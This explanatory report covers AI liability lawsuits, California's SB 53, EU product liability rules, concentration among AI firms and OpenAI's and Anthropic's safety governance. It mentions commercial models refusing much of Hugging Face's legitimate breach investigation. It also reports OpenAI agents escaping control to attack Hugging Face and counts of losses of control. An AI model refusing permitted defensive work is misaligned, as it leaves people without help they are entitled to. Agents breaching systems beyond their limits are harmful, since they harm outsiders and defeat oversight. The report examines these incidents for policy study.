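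The eight states are Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026), they want courts to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. This is the most ambitious request in any of the suits, and probably the hardest to win. Judges usually fit an order to the violation, and misleading parents about a chatbot has little to do with self-improving models. There is also no agreed test of alignment, so a judge could not easily tell whether OpenAI had complied. OpenAI says it has added protections for younger users and will keep improving them, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026).

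British Columbia sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in a US federal court in San Francisco over the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, which killed eight people. The province alleges that OpenAI flagged the shooter's account in June 2025, and that reviewers saw a credible risk and recommended telling the authorities. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) reports that the company's leaders declined because the case did not meet their threshold of a "credible and imminent" threat. OpenAI closed the account, but the shooter opened another. Altman later apologised for not alerting police.

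The province must first show that OpenAI had a legal duty to warn anyone. US law generally doesn't require people to prevent a stranger's crime. In the 1976 *Tarasoff* case, California's Supreme Court made an exception for psychotherapists whose patients seriously threaten someone. British Columbia could argue that a company whose reviewers identified a threat is in a similar position. OpenAI could reply that it is not a therapist, and that such a duty would push AI companies to report large numbers of harmless users. The province must also show that the police would have prevented the shooting if OpenAI had called them. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, has separately asked for changes to Canada's Criminal Code so that AI companies can face prosecution, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*.

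### Wrongful deaths, and whether a chatbot is a product

Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI and Google in October 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of an age check, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. Lawyers' accounts of the ruling differ. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says she left open whether the chatbot was a product. *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026*, from Moody's, comes closer, reporting that she rejected the companies' argument that it was only a service.

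That ruling came before any trial and doesn't bind other courts. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and several others, without disclosing the terms or admitting liability, according to Fortune (2026). The settlements spared the families years of litigation, but they meant no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused a death.

The next test may come in San Francisco, where a court has coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI (The National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). Adam Raine's parents filed one of them after he died by suicide at 16. In July, plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge that the number of suits could soon grow from about two dozen to at least 50 (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026).

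Not all the victims in these cases used ChatGPT. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself after allegedly delusional conversations with the chatbot. His estate is suing in federal court over his suicide, and a state case concerns her death. In April a federal judge declined to pause the federal case for the state one, Daily Journal (2026) reports. Adams never agreed to OpenAI's terms of use and could not have heeded a warning on the screen, so her case is more like that of someone a frontier model might harm in a large-scale attack.

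In October, OpenAI asked a court to dismiss three suits over the Florida State University shooting, arguing that ChatGPT isn't a product and that the company is not liable when criminals misuse factual information (Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). Technology companies also often rely on free speech and on Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. Both defences failed in a social media case in June, when a California judge upheld a verdict of millions of dollars against Meta and YouTube because the harm came from the design of their platforms, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* (2026). Meta expects a higher court to overturn the verdict.

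These defences would matter much less after a cyberattack. An agent that uses stolen credentials to enter a server is not publishing someone else's post, and free speech law does not protect hacking.

### Penalties under SB 53

California's frontier AI law lets only the attorney general sue a large developer for penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. Violations include failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, making false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and not following the company's own safety framework. New York's RAISE Act sets the maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

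In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had classed the model's hacking ability as "High". The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misaligned behaviour, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the company had meant to require those safeguards only when a model could also work on its own for long periods. It said it was confident it had complied with the law.

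The dispute exposes a weakness in SB 53. A company writes the framework it must follow, so vague wording gives it a defence, and it can comply more easily by promising less. The attorney general could reply that the text should be read by its ordinary meaning, whatever the company intended. Even if the state won, OpenAI would pay at most $1 million for a single violation.

### The EU's new product liability rules

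The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that people use online. US courts are still arguing about whether software is a product. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the old rules, though a company that substantially modifies one may bring it under the new rules.

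Claimants must show a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but they don't have to prove carelessness. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect or the link once the claimant has shown that it is likely. This would help a family that can't examine how a chatbot works.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. Only individuals can claim, so a company such as Hugging Face could not use it to recover its own losses. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity and doesn't cover a research model that never reaches the market. In 2025 the European Commission dropped a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue over careless use of AI.

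### Why liability may fail for a catastrophe

Liability gives a company a reason to prevent harm it may have to pay for. This stops working when the harm is larger than the company can pay. If *p* is the probability of a disaster, *H* the harm and *A* the most a court could collect, the company's expected cost is *p* × min(*H*, *A*), while society's is *p* × *H*.

Suppose a project has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion. A company worth $850 billion can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is $850 million. A $2 billion safeguard that removed the risk would leave society $8 billion better off but the company $1.15 billion worse off. The real gap would be wider, because the company's value would collapse after such a disaster and its creditors would compete for what was left. A company this size could pay for a disaster at California's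 $1 billion threshold, so the problem mainly concerns much larger catastrophes and smaller developers.

No court would remain after an existential catastrophe to hear the case, so fear of lawsuits gives a developer no extra reason to prevent extinction. Its executives still have a reason to prevent it, because they would die too.

It may also be impossible to prove what caused the harm. After an engineered pandemic, investigators might never learn which AI model had helped the people who made the pathogen, or whether they could have made it without one. In 1980 California's Supreme Court let women whose mothers had taken the drug DES seek damages from its manufacturers in proportion to their market shares, because nobody could tell which company's pills had caused the injuries. That solution worked because the pills were practically identical. AI models differ greatly in their safeguards,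 so dividing damages by market share would punish careful developers along with careless ones.

### Proposed remedies

Governments could require developers to carry insurance, as the US does for nuclear power. Each US nuclear plant needs $500 million in private cover, and after a large accident all operators would contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Insurers might refuse to cover a developer that tests agents without monitoring, because they would have to pay for an accident. But insurers set prices from past losses, and no AI catastrophe has happened. Some large US insurers asked regulators in 2025 to let them exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies, which suggests that they would be reluctant to sell catastrophe cover. Even $16 billion would cover less than 2% of the losses from a trillion-dollar disaster. And insurance could not compensate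 anyone if a disaster killed all of humanity, as happens in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario that Moody's discusses.

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed another approach in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Since courts can't collect damages after a catastrophe, he would have them award punitive damages after smaller incidents that reveal the same danger. Suppose each test of a model has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $1 million breach, and a 1 in a million chance of causing $1 trillion in harm that nobody could pay for. The expected uncollectable harm is $1 million per test. Because only one test in 100 leads to a breach that someone can sue over, courts would have to award $100 million in punitive damages for each breach. That would give the company a reason to prevent the catastrophe as well as the breach.

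That award is 100 times the actual damage. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation would be constitutional, and most states allow punitive awards only for malicious or reckless conduct. A legislature could relax the states' rules but not the constitutional limit. Judges and juries would also have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, and a tenfold error in that estimate would change the award tenfold. Large awards might also lead companies to hide near misses. Finally, only someone who has suffered at least a small loss can sue, so a developer would pay nothing for an escape that harmed no outsider.

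Personal liability is meant for executives who gain from taking risks and would lose little if the company went bankrupt. The threat of prison or personal ruin could influence them even when the company could never pay for the damage. But unless the law forbids it, companies can weaken this threat by insuring their executives or reimbursing their legal costs, as they often do. Prosecutors might also go after whichever employee was closest to the failure, as they did after the fatal Uber crash. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by copying the US rule that makes chief executives personally certify their company's financial reports. An AI company's chief executive would certify that the company's tests had the safeguards it described, and would face penalties for knowingly certifying something false. A fair objection is that executives would respond by promising less.

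## How control by a few firms affects oversight

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among them because they rent most of their computing power. How concentrated control over AI looks therefore depends on whether one counts chips, models, money or votes.

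### Measures of concentration

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates how much computing power the leading developers use, whoever owns it. These estimates are rougher than estimates of who owns it, because Google and Meta don't say how much of their computing power goes to frontier models and how much to advertising or cloud customers. Epoch AI's chip estimates rely partly on what Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has disclosed about its customers.

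| Measure | Share | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power owned by the five largest owners | 71% | End of 2025 |
| Computing power used by OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab | Probably under 50% | End of 2025 |
| Computing power used by OpenAI and Anthropic alone | 15–20% | End of 2025 |
| Nvidia's data center revenue from its four or five largest customers | About 50% | 2024 to early 2026 |
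| California's AI venture capital linked to OpenAI and Anthropic | 50% of $366 billion | 2026 |

The leading developers' share of the world's computing power could rise quickly. Epoch AI calculates that if two companies had 20% of the total and quadrupled their computing power every year while the world's tripled, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. This is an illustration, not a forecast, and it would require an enormous increase in the companies' spending.

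OpenAI's sales were running at about $50 billion a year by the end of September, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over alleged breach of trust* (2026). Anthropic's had reportedly approached $45 billion by May, after tripling in the first quarter. These figures project a year's sales from a shorter period, so they can overstate actual sales if sales later fall.

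Shares of frontier models are harder to calculate, because they depend on which models count as frontier and outsiders can't count unreleased ones. By late 2026 the strongest public models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weights models were Chinese and some months behind them.

Voting control is even more concentrated. Mark Zuckerberg held about 61% of the votes at Meta in 2025, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together held just over half at its parent company, Alphabet. Other shareholders can't outvote them on any issue, including safety. At OpenAI, a nonprofit with a minority of the shares appoints the directors. Anthropic has given a similar role to a trust.

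The split between owners and users of chips helps regulators because an official who wants to stop a training run can approach either the developer or the company that rents it the computers. That company is sometimes a competitor. For example, Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent data center capacity from Elon Musk's xAI. But the company that owns the computers may not know what its customer is training, so although it could cut off the power to a dangerous run, it might not be able to identify one.

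### What only the companies know

California says in its complaint against OpenAI that the extent of the company's violations is unknown because of its "lack of transparency", the Associated Press reports. OpenAI replies that it has published detailed technical and independent reports. Both can be right, because OpenAI has published a great deal about the July breach but decides what outsiders learn about its other incidents.

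Employees are one of the few other sources of information, and in October OpenAI fired three safety researchers. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said the company told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was part of his job. OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It didn't say what information was involved, so outsiders can't tell whose account is right.

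In either case, the three researchers said the firings had discouraged colleagues from speaking freely. The small number of developers may make this worse, because someone who studies the most capable models has few other places to work. But these developers compete hard for researchers, so a well-known researcher may have less to fear from being fired than most whistleblowers do.

Concentration arguably also makes information easier to get. California obtained its count of more than 80 losses of control from one company. If the same tests had taken place at 200 companies, the state would have had to find all 200 and persuade or compel each to search its records. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, describes inquiries into major developers' security by California and the Federal Trade Commission within days of each other, and both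 agencies could easily identify which companies to ask.

The developers know little about one another's safety practices, though. OpenAI says it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. A regulator that collected the same information from each developer could tell them all how their practices compare, without saying which developer follows which.

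### Reliance on a few suppliers

Safeguards on commercial models blocked Hugging Face's investigation of the July attack. Fortune reports that Anthropic's Opus and Fable models refused much of the work. To finish it, Hugging Face depended on GLM-5.2, an open-weights model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Hugging Face ran the model on its own computers, which also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials from leaving its systems.

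Willison calls the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes it harder to secure software. OpenAI had switched off safeguards for its agents, while investigators at Hugging Face, the victim, had to work within another company's safeguards. But Hugging Face says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. Loosening them for everyone would also help attackers.

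One remedy is to verify defenders in advance. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access program after the breach, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI details how its models went rogue, attacked Hugging Face*. But such a program lets the developer decide who counts as a defender, and a company investigating an attack may need help against that developer's own agents. Small businesses are also unlikely to join before they need help. Government cybersecurity agencies could issue a credential that every major developer accepts, so that victims would not have to apply to each one during an attack.

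The other danger is that many users lose the same supplier at once. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, customers everywhere lost both models on the same evening, though most could switch to an older model or a competitor's. Because Anthropic runs Fable 5 centrally, it could also add a new filter for all the model's users when it restored access. If users had run their own copies, each would have had to install the filter, and some never would have.

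A hospital or bank can reduce the danger of relying on one AI supplier by testing a second supplier's model on its essential tasks. It should also check whether the two suppliers depend on the same cloud company. Amazon and Google both provide computing power to Anthropic and have signed cloud agreements with OpenAI, so models from the two developers could fail together.

### Lobbying, elections and state laws

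AI developers have spent heavily on politics, though not all on the same side. Leading the Future, a political group that wants one national set of AI rules, began in 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The group campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

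Direct lobbying costs much less. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending about $3 million on federal lobbying, and Meta about $26 million, though much of Meta's lobbying concerned other subjects. None of these sums measures how much influence the money had, because a legislator may already have agreed with the donor, or the donor may have backed a candidate who was going to win anyway.

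Anthropic's donation is evidence that a few firms don't simply buy the laws they want, since their money partly cancels out. But a candidate who wants rules that both OpenAI and Anthropic dislike, such as a long compulsory pause, has no comparable donor. The companies' disagreement may therefore widen the debate less than their spending suggests.

The main dispute has been over whether federal law should override state law. Many companies want it to, because otherwise they would have to follow different rules in each state. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) reports three federal attempts to prevent state regulation, all of which Bonta opposed.

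In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who later introduced the FRONTIER Act, circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have barred states for three years from regulating AI model development, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). State attorneys general could still have sought penalties, but the federal government could have frozen a state's lawsuit by filing its own. Under such a rule, a federal case could have halted a state case such as California's, even if federal officials then pursued their own less vigorously.

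Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for stricter rules on technology companies, said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". But the draft would also have required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and accept audits by licensed outside organisations. NetChoice, a technology trade group, objected to the audits. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen worried that the government would not have enough staff to enforce the duties. A legislator could answer both Haworth and the companies by overriding a state duty only where the federal law imposes an equal or stricter one.

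Companies can also influence governments without lobbying, because governments depend on them for revenue. According to the Los Angeles Times, the AI investment boom helped move California's budget from a deficit of several billion dollars to a surplus of several billion, and half the venture capital was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. California sued OpenAI anyway, but this dependence could still affect what the state asks for, because an order that drove OpenAI's research out of California would be expensive for the state as well as the company.

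### OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In 2025 it wanted to turn its business into a more conventional company that could raise more money and eventually sell shares to the public. To do this, it had to avoid objections from the attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it holds assets.

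The two states agreed in October 2025, with conditions. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, would keep control of the new company, a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation received only 26% of the shares, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). But it holds a special class of stock that gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. Robert Bartlett, a professor at Stanford Law School, called oversight by a minority stakeholder unusual, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

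For incidents, the most important part of the agreements is the Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board. Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee oversees safety in model development and deployment and has an "effective approval right" over OpenAI's actions on safety and security. It can require safety measures, including halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists similar conditions.

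Not For Private Gain (2026), an assessment by two advocacy groups that had followed the restructuring, compared these promises with the public record in September. The table adds what has become known since.

| Condition | What is publicly known |
|---|---|
| The committee can require safety measures and halt releases | It formally requested two delays before the breach, its chair testified |
| Directors must consider only the mission, not profit, on safety and security | The company's charter says so, but its deliberations are private |
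| The company must give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs | No staff dedicated to overseeing the company had been announced by September |
| At least one director besides the committee's chair must serve only on the Foundation's board | Paul Christiano joined in September, about six weeks before the deadline |
| The company must publish a yearly report on progress toward its mission | It had published none by September, when the first was nearly due |

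### Whether the safety committee worked in July

The committee did not prevent the Hugging Face breach. Its power to halt releases did not help, because OpenAI never meant to release the main model involved. But the agreement also covers development, and pausing tests is a safety measure, so the committee could probably have kept the hacking tests suspended after the outage of 4–5 July.

The committee could have done that only if it knew what was happening. Its chair, Zico Kolter, has the right to attend the company's board meetings and receive any information the directors receive. But he learns little that way if staff have not told the directors either. The warning about the agents' message board had not reached even the leaders handling the July outage, so it had probably not reached the directors. OpenAI has not said publicly what the committee knew before the breach.

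This makes it hard to say whether the committee failed or never had a chance to act. A better arrangement would require staff to notify the committee directly within a day or two of any loss of control. As Not For Private Gain points out, the committee's members are part-time, so they would also need their own staff to tell serious notices from routine ones.

The committee had a clearer role afterwards. In July, OpenAI said the committee was overseeing the company's review of the breach. Christiano, a longtime AI safety researcher, joined the committee in September. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that outsiders should judge every developer by results they can verify. The committee now has a member who is willing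 to say this in public, but his appointment doesn't show that the company will do what he recommends.

*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, reports that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors, all except Christiano and Kolter, also sit on the company's board. These nine have to supervise decisions they helped make. Two directors who joined both boards in 2026 also run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The agreement requires directors on both boards to take yearly training on their duties, which may help them recognise a conflict of interest but doesn't remove it.

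Even the two separate directors have a financial conflict of interest. The Foundation is the largest charity in the US, with $167 billion, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Most of that wealth comes from its stake in OpenAI. If the committee halts an important model and OpenAI's value falls by a tenth, the Foundation could lose more than $10 billion that it might have spent on medical research. Under the agreement, directors must ignore such losses in safety decisions. Publishing the committee's decisions and reasons would make it easier to believe that they do.

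OpenAI also has two safety policies, one stricter than the other. Its Preparedness Framework covers internally deployed models and commits the company to stop further development of a model that reaches a critical level of danger. In May 2026, OpenAI published a narrower Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's SB 53 and EU rules. Not For Private Gain says this second framework mostly covers externally deployed models and omits the commitment to stop. SB 53's penalties apply to the framework a company publishes under that law, so OpenAI's stricter promises may be harder to enforce.

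The attorneys general of California and Delaware can enforce their 2025 agreements with OpenAI, and California's agreement sends disputes to the San Francisco Superior Court. So far California has used other laws instead. International Business Times UK reports that the state's November lawsuit names the OpenAI Foundation as a defendant, so California is suing the body it had relied on to supervise OpenAI. Delaware has not yet gone beyond the subpoena that Baker reported.

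### Evidence from the Musk trial

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who left and started a competitor, sued the company and Sam Altman, alleging that they had abandoned its charitable purpose. A jury threw out his lawsuit in 2026, PBS reports. The trial still produced sworn testimony about how OpenAI governs itself, which the public rarely gets to see.

Kolter's testimony was the most favourable to OpenAI. He said that besides its two formal requests for delay, the committee had held up other models by asking for more information, and had met no resistance. This shows that the committee used its powers at least sometimes. But the public doesn't know how long the delays were or what changed as a result.

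Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, was less reassuring when he testified that the Foundation was "a grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about whether the Foundation had safety researchers, so he may only have been describing who does the research. But under the agreements, the Foundation is responsible for checking the company's safety work as well as making grants.

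EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of California civic groups, also cites text messages between Altman and two Microsoft executives, which it says raise the question of whether Microsoft, a major investor, hand-picked OpenAI's board. The coalition, which had opposed OpenAI's restructuring from early on, asked Bonta to revisit the 2025 agreement and get an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets. Messages about possible directors give an attorney general a reason to ask who proposed each one, but they don't prove that Microsoft chose them.

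### Anthropic's trust, and its critics

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which means its directors may weigh a public purpose against profit. Its main internal check is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees own no shares personally, but the trust holds a special class of stock that lets them elect some of the directors. Anthropic designed that power to grow in stages until the trustees could elect a majority. Court filings in 2025 showed that Google, a large investor, owned 14% of Anthropic but had no voting rights or board seat.

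Anthropic's trust has two weaknesses as a safety check. Its stated power is to choose directors, not to halt a model, so it would act slowly and indirectly in an emergency. Anthropic also said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent. It included this provision in case the experiment went wrong, but shareholders might also want to use it if the trustees opposed a profitable release. The strength of the trust would depend partly on how large that majority must be and whether selling shares to the public would make it easier to assemble.

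On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers also cite Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitment to pause unilaterally. The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and more than 1,000 people had signed within a week.

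Anthropic had in effect answered the charge of racing in February, when it argued that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. This is a claim that Anthropic is safer than the alternatives. The statement says Anthropic is not safe, and a company can be safer than all its competitors and still impose an unacceptable risk. Evidence that Anthropic gives METR broader access than OpenAI gives its assessors supports Anthropic's claim, but doesn't settle whether anyone should be building such systems at this speed.

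Anthropic's trust is not much help here either. If its trustees agree that the company has to stay at the frontier to make AI safer, they will appoint directors who think so too. It is easier for an internal check to catch a departure from the company's strategy than a mistake in the strategy itself.

### The case for a few large firms

A government can inspect five companies far more thoroughly than five thousand. It can place examiners in each, learn their systems and call the people in charge. It can also negotiate common limits with them. OpenAI argued in November that shared standards would stop more cautious labs from falling behind, and a few developers could agree on them more easily than many could. They would probably need a law or explicit government approval, since competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back products.

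Stopping a model is also easier when one company has every copy. OpenAI could shut down its agents in July, and the Commerce Department got Fable 5 taken offline within hours. Nobody could have done the same with GLM-5.2 after Z.ai published its weights.

But GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face for that reason. No developer could refuse Hugging Face's requests, read its data or withdraw the model halfway through the investigation. Open weights also let independent researchers study a model without needing its developer's permission or goodwill. Attackers have the same freedom and can remove the model's safeguards.

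Altman has said that power concentrating in a single person or company is one of the two ways AI could go very badly, the other being humans losing control to AI. He and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argue that the future will be safer if power is widely distributed. They compare AI to cars, which became safer through better roads, seat belts and traffic laws. The comparison fits ordinary misuse fairly well but fits the worst cases badly, because one car crash can't kill millions of people and society had decades of crashes to learn from. OpenAI also keeps its most capable models closed, so selling access to them widely would spread their use but not control over them.

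Whether the benefits of open weights outweigh the risks depends on what the model can do. If it adds little to what attackers already have, the benefits are large and the inability to recall the weights does little harm. But a single bad release could outweigh all of those benefits if the model could help someone make a biological weapon. A developer can offer access to a model before publishing its weights, and use the interval to find out which kind of model it has. Governments can protect outsiders from the power of closed developers without open weights, for example by guaranteeing access for researchers and defenders, but they have no comparable way to undo a release.

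### Rules that start at $500 million

California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and the Great American AI Act would have used the same figure. A revenue threshold should favor smaller companies, because only large ones pay for compliance, though critics often say AI regulation protects large companies from smaller competitors. NetChoice warned that the federal draft's audits could expose entrepreneurs' trade secrets, but the audits would have applied only to companies above the revenue threshold.

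The threshold creates a problem for companies just above it. Suppose that safety staff, audits and reports cost $20 million a year whatever a company's size. That would be 4% of revenue for a developer with $500 million in sales and 0.04% for OpenAI. A growing company might sell itself to a larger one instead of paying. Legislators could make this less likely by phasing the duties in as revenue rises.

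A fixed maximum penalty deters large developers less than small ones. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is a serious sum for a start-up, but OpenAI takes in that much about every ten minutes. A maximum set as a percentage of revenue, as in the EU AI Act, would deter large and small developers more equally.

Revenue is also a poor measure of danger. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, at $32 billion in 2025, although it had no product. Such a company could train a frontier model before its revenue reached $500 million, and one that releases its model weights for free might never earn that much. SB 53 would still require these companies to report critical safety incidents if they crossed its computing threshold, but not to publish a safety framework. If the heavier duties applied to any company above a set level of either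 revenue or AI spending, they would cover well-funded developers and still spare most start-ups.

The $500 million threshold therefore probably spares more rivals than it harms. The cost of chips and data centers protects the big developers more than safety laws do, and would keep most competitors out even without those laws.
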